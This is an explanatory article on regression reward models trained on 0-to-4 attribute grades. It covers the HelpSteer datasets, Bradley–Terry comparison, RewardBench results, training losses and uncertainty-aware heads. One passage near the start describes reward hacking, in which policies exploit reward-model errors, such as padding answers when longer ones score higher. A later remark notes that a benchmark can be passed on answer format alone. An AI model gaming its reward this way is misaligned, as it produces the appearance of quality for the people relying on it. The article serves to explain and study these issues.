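# Regression reward models trained on multi-attribute absolute scores

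## Reward models and the two ways to train them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models and to filter text. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which people say which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A regression reward model is instead trained on scores that people give to single responses, usually from 0 to 4, on several attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It learns to predict those scores for new responses.

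### What reward models are for

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses to example prompts. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that imitation alone doesn't teach the model to tell good responses from poor ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds information about which responses are better. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes its standard form: developers collect human preferences between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its responses earn higher rewards.

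Three algorithms for adjusting the policy recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores the policy's responses with the reward model and moves the policy in small steps towards responses that score higher than a second, learned network predicted. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, without a separate reward model.

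In practice, even DPO often uses a reward model to label new training pairs. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them all, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a training pair.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking. For example, policies commonly learn to pad their answers when the reward model favours long answers regardless of quality. To limit reward hacking, developers who use PPO or REINFORCE usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

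Reward models can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one to show, but the language model does not change. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the language model on the chosen responses. Developers also use reward models to score existing training data and discard the low-scoring examples.

### Grades and comparisons

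Take an invented example. Someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, and stops. Answer B gives the same times and goes on for three paragraphs about altitude, egg sizes and peeling. An annotator who grades each answer separately might produce these absolute ratings:

| Attribute (0 to 4) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 |
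| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 3 |

If asked to compare the two answers, the same annotator might say that A is slightly better, a preference that the helpfulness grades don't show. But the comparison doesn't record that length was the reason, or that both answers were fairly good.

Real annotations show the same thing. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade two responses and then place their preference on a scale from "much better" through "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. When two responses had the same helpfulness grade, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Turning grades into pairs also loses information. The paper on the reward model ArmoRM gives the example of a pair with grades 1 and 5, which gets the same label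 as a pair with grades 2 and 3. So neither kind of label is a good substitute for the other. In early experiments for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Bradley–Terry models, the usual kind for comparisons, did relatively poorly on pairs derived from grades.

The two methods also differ in how much annotation work they need. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that grading scales better because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Four responses to a prompt need four gradings or six comparisons, and ten need ten gradings or forty-five comparisons. This advantage disappears with only two responses per prompt, as in the later HelpSteer2 dataset. Grading also depends on a shared scale, since a strict and a lenient annotator can agree that response A is better than response B and still give A different grades.

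### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison supplies a winner and no number, so training needs a rule that connects rewards to winners. The usual rule comes from a model of contests that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward that the model gives response y. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is then

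P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training makes the preferences that people actually expressed as probable as possible. Call the chosen response y_c and the rejected one y_r. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

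loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is about 0.05 when the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the chosen response is 3 points below. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight of each pair in training as 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen reward minus the rejected one. The weight is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response much higher, and approaches 0 as the chosen response moves further ahead. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap.

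The rule rests on assumptions about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the higher total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. No assignment of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a limitation that Fang and colleagues also discuss.

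The data are also sparse. Public chatbot rankings use the same formula to rank whole language models, and Sun and colleagues cite one with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, by contrast, a response is typically compared with only one other, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate value for each response, so the reward model has to predict the value from the text.

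Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is sound but not necessary. A reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out the better one, so any training method that achieves this will do. They propose a plain classifier, but their argument also permits training on grades.

The training data for a regression model already contain the scores to predict, so the model needs no rule relating scores to winners. Training reduces the squared difference between each response's predicted and actual scores. The two kinds of reward model are otherwise built in much the same way. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head", which has a single output for Bradley–Terry and usually one output per attribute for regression. In their slides for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues list OpenAI's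 InstructGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 3 under Bradley–Terry, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B Reward and ArmoRM under regression.

### How researchers measure reward models

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from one test. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores both responses separately and wins the comparison if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing earns 50%. The comparisons fall into four categories:

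- Chat (358) sets a good answer to an ordinary request against a clearly weaker one.
- Chat-Hard (456) has trick questions and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests for refusal of dangerous requests, and also for willingness to answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions.

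The overall score averages the categories, but papers differ on whether to include a fifth, which consists of older test sets and has half weight. As a result, the same 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 reward model scores 92.0 in one paper and 89.3 in another. Chat-Hard is also flawed because part of it treats GPT-4's judgements as correct. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came within 2.2 points of a leading competitor on the subsets with human labels, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those with GPT-4 labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that the competing model was trained on GPT-4's judgements.

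By October 2024 the top score on RewardBench was 94.1, which left little room to tell good models apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties, where several answers are equally right and the model should not strongly favour one. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top score in 2025 was 84.1, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for its own system.

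A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling better than in PPO training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. The link was much weaker in PPO training. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers produced poor ones because they were trained from a different base model than the policy.

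Researchers check whether a reward model has improved a policy by testing the policy, usually with another language model as judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has mostly simple requests with a single requirement, and its usual score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena Hard is more demanding, and more than half of its questions are coding problems that require specialist knowledge. Wang and colleagues caution that GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in their tests, was probably weaker than the best systems it assessed.

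### From SteerLM to joint training

The work on attribute grades described here began at Nvidia in October 2023 with SteerLM. Dong and colleagues trained a language model to write a response's grades as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0". They used it to label large collections of conversations, then trained a second model on those responses and their grades so that users could request particular grades. They presented this method, attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

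HelpSteer followed in November 2023, with 37,120 responses that human annotators had graded on the five attributes above. Wang and colleagues also replaced SteerLM's text-writing predictor with a regression head, which they found worked better. The predictor was still mainly a tool for labelling SteerLM's training data. HelpSteer2, in June 2024, made it a reward model for general use. Wang and colleagues trained it on 10,681 prompts with two graded responses each, and used it with PPO and DPO as well as SteerLM.

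ArmoRM appeared the same month, from the University of Illinois and the University of Wisconsin. It predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets, and a small gating network weights each attribute based on the prompt. In October 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* added comparisons to the responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had already graded, which allowed the first direct test of the two training methods on matched data. It also combined the methods by starting Bradley–Terry training from a finished regression model. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both methods at once, training two heads on one shared language model.

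Training reward models on comparisons remains the default, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still described the Bradley–Terry design as standard in October 2026. SteerLM has become a baseline for newer methods. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026), for example, compares its method with a model trained in the SteerLM style.

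## The attribute ratings: how they are collected and what they contain

A regression reward model learns to reproduce grades, so it can only distinguish the traits its annotators graded. One early source of such grades was *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, most of them written by the project's more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers also rated messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour and other traits, and ranked alternative replies to the same message.

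Nvidia used these ratings for SteerLM, but Wang and colleagues found that some responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or long-winded, and that results were weak on tasks that start from a reference text, such as summarising. The attributes also fitted many tasks badly. For example, creativity and humour can improve a story but don't help with classification. In the OpenAssistant data, creativity had a correlation of only 0.34 with overall quality, and humour one of −0.10. (A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues therefore chose attributes that apply to almost any request.

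### The five attributes

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 define the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale in nearly the same words:

| Attribute | What it measures | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | Useless, misses the essence of the request | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and nothing required is missing | Entirely wrong, or the task not attempted | Entirely right and complete |
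| Coherence | Whether the response is clear, consistent and free of repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent |
| Complexity | How advanced the language is | Children can understand it | An expert in the field could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the response is for what the user asked | As short as possible | Very long, wordy or detailed |

The intermediate scores also have definitions. For correctness, a 2 means the response mixes right and wrong information, and a 3 means it has small omissions but nothing misleading.

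Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are rated from bad to good. Complexity and verbosity describe style, and neither end of those scales is inherently better. Verbosity also depends on the request, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and drops to 3 for helpfulness. In another example, a response that attributes eczema to a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because the explanation is false but easy to follow.

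For HelpSteer2, annotators also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as contradictions or missing information, and gave each response a pass or fail for safety. The reward models train only on the five grades.

### From one annotator to three

HelpSteer has 37,120 responses to 10,459 prompts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates. A single Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters generated four responses to each prompt, and quality checks later removed some of them. About 200 annotators in the United States graded the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Each response had one annotator, who graded it independently of the other responses to the same prompt.

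HelpSteer2 is smaller, with 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, but Wang and colleagues put far more work into each response. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The two responses to each prompt come from different sources, mostly three generations of Nvidia models, with some from the open model Mixtral and from human writers. At least three annotators graded every response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

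In HelpSteer2, each annotator graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues found that this made the grades better calibrated, since an annotator who thinks response A is much better than response B can make the grades reflect that. The absolute ratings are therefore partly comparative.

The team then kept the three annotations for each sample that agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which the helpfulness grades still differed by more than 2 points. In all, the team and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The final data reach 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Selecting for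 agreement raises these figures, so two new annotators would probably agree less.

### GPT-4 as the annotator

Using a language model to grade responses is cheaper. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the grades consistent, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written standard for every grade, showed it all four responses to an instruction at once, and required a rationale with each score.

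Two reward models were trained on UltraFeedback mixed with older human preference data to test whether separate attributes help. On four test sets, the model that used the average of the four attribute grades agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time, and the one that used a single overall grade agreed 69.9% of the time. Most of the gap came from one test set. The attribute grades may also have done better only because GPT-4 could see the alternative responses when giving them, whereas it gave the overall grades to one response at a time.

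Nvidia's researchers decided against using GPT-4's grades for HelpSteer because they did not trust them without human checks, and because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of its labels. GPT-4 scores 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human annotations, and it tends to prefer its own responses.

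### Why five grades carry fewer than five signals

If the five attributes were unrelated, every graded response would give a reward model five separate pieces of information. The statistics that Wang and colleagues report for the two datasets show that it gives fewer:

| Attribute | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
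|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are almost the same grade. Their correlation is 0.943, so correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Predicting helpfulness from correctness alone gives a typical error of about 0.4 points. The definitions partly explain this. Correctness includes completeness and whether the response carried out the task, so a response that leaves out something the user asked for loses points on both attributes. Wang and colleagues also suggest that, once nearly all responses are coherent, their helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. HelpSteer2 used three annotators where HelpSteer used one, which probably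 raised the correlation further by reducing random error in both grades.

Coherence ratings average 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are at or near the top of the scale and the reward model has few incoherent ones to learn from. Annotators also agreed only moderately on coherence, so part of the little variation in these ratings is noise.

The overlap was already large in HelpSteer. In a regression analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and they took this as evidence that the set of attributes was comprehensive. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness, about 0.853), so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing to the prediction.

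Complexity and verbosity ratings carry their own information, which is about style. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues welcome this because a reward model trained on such data can learn that longer answers are not generally more helpful. However, the low correlation doesn't prove that annotators were indifferent to length, since it would also be close to zero if they disliked both very short and very long answers.

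HelpSteer2 therefore has roughly one strong signal of quality, a weak one from coherence, and two descriptions of style. Results from trained reward models are consistent with this. For the 340-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that using the helpfulness score alone, instead of a weighted sum of all five attributes, lowered the RewardBench result by only 1.0 point. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, slightly above the 92.4 of one trained on all five.

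### How the training data affected RewardBench scores

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of more than 160,000 human comparisons. They also trained a larger model, Nemotron-4 340B, on HelpSteer2.

| Base model and training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
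| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, OpenAssistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 use the same five attributes and the same scale, but the reward model trained on HelpSteer scores 22.7 points lower. It ranks last, behind a model trained on plain comparisons, so collecting attribute ratings is not enough to produce a good reward model.

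The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotation. HelpSteer's prompts are mostly business tasks with long reference texts and average about 2,500 characters, while HelpSteer2's are conversational and average about 700. HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long, come from stronger and more varied models, and had more annotators and stricter filtering. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

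The gap also varies by category. The model trained on HelpSteer scores slightly higher on Chat than the one trained on HelpSteer2, but close to chance on Safety and Reasoning. HelpSteer2 wasn't designed for those two categories either, and it excludes coding prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise helpful and factually correct answers carries over to safety and reasoning.

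Several details of the test favoured HelpSteer2. The team reused HelpSteer2's training settings for the other datasets, and trained for two passes over HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 but one over HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant. They also chose the weights for combining HelpSteer2's attribute scores by searching for the best RewardBench result. These advantages are unlikely to explain the 9.7-point lead over OpenAssistant, but they make its exact size uncertain.

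ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT-4's grades, was also competitive. It scored 90.8, above the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, but trailed it on Chat-Hard (76.8 against 80.3).

These results are all from 2024, and by May 2025 the best reward models scored above 95%. Wang and colleagues also point out that the chosen and rejected responses to RewardBench's mathematics questions present their final answers in different formats, so a reward model can score well on these questions without checking the mathematics.

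### Nvidia's move away from attribute grades

Nvidia's next two datasets, both from March 2025, dropped the five attributes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that fixed attributes may miss some of what matters about a response. For example, a low correctness grade doesn't show where the mistake is, which is a serious drawback when the response is thousands of words long.

They instead asked annotators for 50 to 250 words of feedback on each of 81,642 responses, and used it to train one model to criticise responses and another to revise them. The feedback still includes an absolute rating, because annotators began by stating that the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. These levels match the old helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The team also filtered these ratings as they had the earlier ones, keeping the three annotators who agreed most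 and dropping cases of strong disagreement.

The second dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, uses the same pool of prompts and responses but consists of comparisons. Annotators rated their preference on the scale from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and justified it in a sentence or two. The reward models trained on the resulting 40,476 pairs are mainly Bradley–Terry models. Wang and colleagues justify the new dataset by its harder, more varied tasks and its better-qualified annotators, who needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. They don't claim that comparisons are better than grades.

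Other developers were also building comparison datasets. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from late 2024, combine existing collections, including HelpSteer2.

A preference doesn't show why the annotator chose one answer over the other, as in the example about boiling an egg. For code, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program was correct. A reward model trained only on these code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only correctness and where guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect the score was low because annotators also considered style.

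The reward models were also biased toward long answers. The model trained on all the English comparisons preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The model trained on the multilingual comparisons fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so this bias depends on the particular data and does not come from the comparison format alone.

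## The regression head: from a response to five predicted scores

A regression reward model contains a language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers give every token a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The regression head predicts the grades from the last token's vector, which an ordinary language model would turn into probabilities for the next token.

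### From text to five numbers

The computation has four steps:

1. The prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response enter the model as one text.
2. The layers compute a vector for every token. Each vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it.
3. The model takes the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. In the HelpSteer2 models of Wang and colleagues, this token marks the end of the response.
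4. The head multiplies this vector by a separate set of weights for each attribute, which gives five numbers.

Write h(x, y) for the last token's vector and w_k for the weights of attribute k. The predicted score is

ŝ_k(x, y) = w_k · h(x, y), for k = 1, …, 5

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In Llama 3 70B the vector has 8,192 entries, so the head has 5 × 8,192 = 40,960 weights, compared with 70 billion in the whole model. Almost all of the computation behind the scores therefore happens in the language model, before the head. The head doesn't restrict its output to the grading scale, so a prediction can be 4.2 or −0.1.

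Training compares the predictions with the annotators' ratings s_k. The loss for one response is the mean squared error:

loss = (1/5) · Σ_k (ŝ_k − s_k)²

Here is an invented example:

| Attribute | Predicted | Rating | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Correctness | 2.8 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 3.7 | 4 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Complexity | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
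| Verbosity | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.34, so the loss is 0.068. Each training update changes the weights to reduce the loss. It pushes each prediction in proportion to its error, so here it pushes complexity up four times as strongly as it pushes helpfulness down. The updates usually change the language model as well as the head, although ArmoRM trains only a linear layer on a frozen model.

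Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, squared error penalises a model that gets the gap between two responses' scores right but scores both too high.

### What squared error rewards

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the responses in a group, and annotators gave half of them a 2 and the other half a 4. Predicting 2 or 4 for all of them gives an average squared error of 2, and predicting 3 gives an average of 1. In general, the average squared error equals the variance of the ratings plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean. The prediction doesn't affect the variance, so predicting the mean minimizes the error. A regression head therefore estimates the expected rating, which may be a rating that nobody gave. A predicted 3 can mean that annotators would agree on a 3, that they would split between 2 and 4, or that the model can't distinguish the response from better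 and worse ones.

Squared error also treats the steps between grades as equal. Predicting 2 for a response rated 3 adds the same loss as predicting 3 for one rated 4. But in correctness, many users would care more about the step from 2 to 3 than the step from 3 to 4, because a response rated 2 contains wrong information while one rated 3 only has small omissions.

The formula weights all five attributes equally, but those whose ratings vary more have more influence. A model that always predicted each attribute's average would have a loss of 0.94, going by the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2. Helpfulness and correctness each have a standard deviation of 1.27, while the other three attributes range from 0.65 to 0.76. The first two account for about 68% of the 0.94, so most of the error that training can remove comes from two attributes that get nearly the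 same ratings.

Wang and colleagues argue that predicting the other attributes still helps, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately can learn to tell length from quality. The later RewardBench result for training on helpfulness alone does not support this argument.

### The HelpSteer2 recipe

HelpSteer2's training set has about 20,300 responses, 95% of the total. Wang and colleagues trained on it for two epochs (full passes through the data), updating the model after each batch of 128 responses. That makes 317 updates, which matches the number in Nvidia's guide to reproducing the work, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*. The guide's setup uses 64 processors.

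The learning rate sets the size of each update. Wang and colleagues tried five values for each model and chose 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70-billion-parameter model and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the 340-billion-parameter model. They raised the rate to the chosen value over the first 10 updates and then held it constant. They saved versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest squared error on the remaining 5% of the data. The version with the lowest error isn't guaranteed to rank responses best, which is what RewardBench measures.

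The choice of language model also affects performance. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, applied a similar recipe to 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used batches of 64, searched ten learning rates for each model, and also trained Bradley–Terry versions. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3% to 14%, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

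Earlier fine-tuning also makes a large difference. A reward model that Ahrabian and colleagues built on the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one built on a supervised fine-tuned version scored 84.2. HelpSteer2's 70-billion-parameter reward model started from a purely pretrained model, whereas the *HelpSteer2-Preference* models start from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in Nvidia's guide. This is probably one reason the score for training on all five attributes rose from 88.8 to 92.4 between the two papers.

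The guide is for an older Nvidia library. Nvidia's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, which covers the library's successor, lists only Bradley–Terry reward models as supported.

### Pooling datasets with different attributes

Few datasets cover the same attributes. To train one predictor on both HelpSteer's five attributes and four from OpenAssistant (quality, toxicity, humour and creativity), Wang and colleagues rescaled the OpenAssistant ratings to run from 0 to 4 and gave the model nine outputs, although no response had grades for all nine attributes.

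Filling the gaps with zeros would teach the model that every HelpSteer response is humourless. Instead, the training data contain a placeholder, −100, wherever a grade is missing, and the loss skips it. Let m_k be 1 if the response has a grade for attribute k and 0 if it doesn't. The loss becomes

loss = Σ_k m_k (ŝ_k − s_k)² / Σ_k m_k

A HelpSteer response then trains five outputs, and an OpenAssistant response trains the other four. Both also update the shared language model, so training on one dataset can improve predictions for the other. Freezing the language model prevents this, because training then changes only each attribute's own weights.

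Skipping missing grades does not make grades from different datasets comparable. OpenAssistant's "quality" is close in meaning to HelpSteer's "helpfulness", but different people graded them under different instructions, so the two stay separate outputs. An output is also meaningful only if it was trained on some labels. Nvidia's guide keeps nine outputs even when training on HelpSteer2 alone, which has grades for only five, so users have to ignore the other four.

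### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A single predicted score does not show two kinds of uncertainty. Annotators may disagree about a response (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may have seen too little similar text to judge it (epistemic uncertainty). In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) address the first kind with a head that predicts a bell curve for each attribute. The head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation d per attribute, so the five HelpSteer2 attributes need ten outputs. They tested two ways to train the head.

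One is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible under the predicted curves. Apart from a constant, the loss for one attribute is

loss = (s − μ)² / (2d²) + log d

A wide curve reduces the penalty for a wrong mean, but the second term increases the loss as the curve widens. For the complexity prediction above, which was off by 0.4, the loss is 5.70 if d is 0.1, −0.42 if d is 0.4, and 0.08 if d is 1. The loss is lowest when the spread matches the size of the error, so the model learns to predict wide curves for responses whose ratings it tends to predict poorly.

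The other way is to draw a random score from the predicted curve and apply squared error to it. The average loss is then (μ − s)² + d², which always falls as the spread d shrinks. Lou and colleagues prove that the updates reduce the spread for every input, and in practice it fell to about 0.01. The result is close to an ordinary regression head trained with some random noise in its predicted scores.

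They compared both methods with plain squared error by training two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models further on HelpSteer2. The RewardBench scores were:

| Training on HelpSteer2 | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Plain squared error | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Squared error on sampled scores | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

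The FsfairX results are more informative, since Skywork-RM had already been trained on HelpSteer2. With FsfairX, sampling beat plain squared error by 1.6 points, and Lou and colleagues say the noise made the model more robust. But each sampled-score model is the average of two models trained with different random seeds, while the maximum-likelihood models are not averaged in this way. In a separate test, averaging improved the sampled-score model considerably and the plain one only slightly, so some of the 1.6 points may come from averaging.

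Maximum likelihood, unlike plain squared error, learns a variance for each attribute, but it ranked responses slightly worse. Lou and colleagues use the variances to flag doubtful scores, adding them up across attributes and treating a high total as a warning. A policy trained with repeated rounds of DPO on only the half of the training pairs with the lowest uncertainty did much better than one trained on all the pairs, though they did not compare this with discarding half of the pairs at random. In PPO training, a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty won 60.2% of comparisons against its starting point, and penalising responses with uncertain scores raised this rate.

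The predicted spread mixes disagreement among annotators with the model's own errors. The model trains on one score per attribute for each response, so it can only learn how far ratings tend to fall from its predictions. HelpSteer2 had also dropped the responses on which annotators disagreed most. The method assumes that errors on different attributes are independent, which is doubtful for helpfulness and correctness because an annotator who overlooks a factual mistake will probably overrate both.

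To detect when a model lacks knowledge, Lou and colleagues trained three such models and measured how far apart their rewards were. The models disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is weak because the inputs listed are just three multiplication problems, compared with three prompts from HelpSteer2. Uncertainty can also be estimated without grades. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a framework for reward models that predict upper and lower bounds on a Bradley–Terry reward.

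### Predicting quantiles

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent a response that half of the annotators love and the other half hate. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids choosing a shape by predicting quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the score that 90% of ratings fall at or below. For a quantile τ and a prediction q, the loss is

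τ · (s − q) if the rating s is at or above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − s) if it is below

With τ = 0.9 and a prediction of 3, the loss is 0.9 for a rating of 4 and 0.1 for a rating of 2. Per unit of error, the loss weighs ratings above the prediction nine times as heavily as ratings below it, so training raises the prediction until only about a tenth of the ratings lie above it. With τ = 0.5, the loss weighs both sides equally and the prediction is the median.

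Dorka's model, QRM, predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes. That makes 361 linear outputs on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Freezing the model keeps training compute low, because its vectors need computing only once. As in ArmoRM, a gating network computes the aggregation weights.

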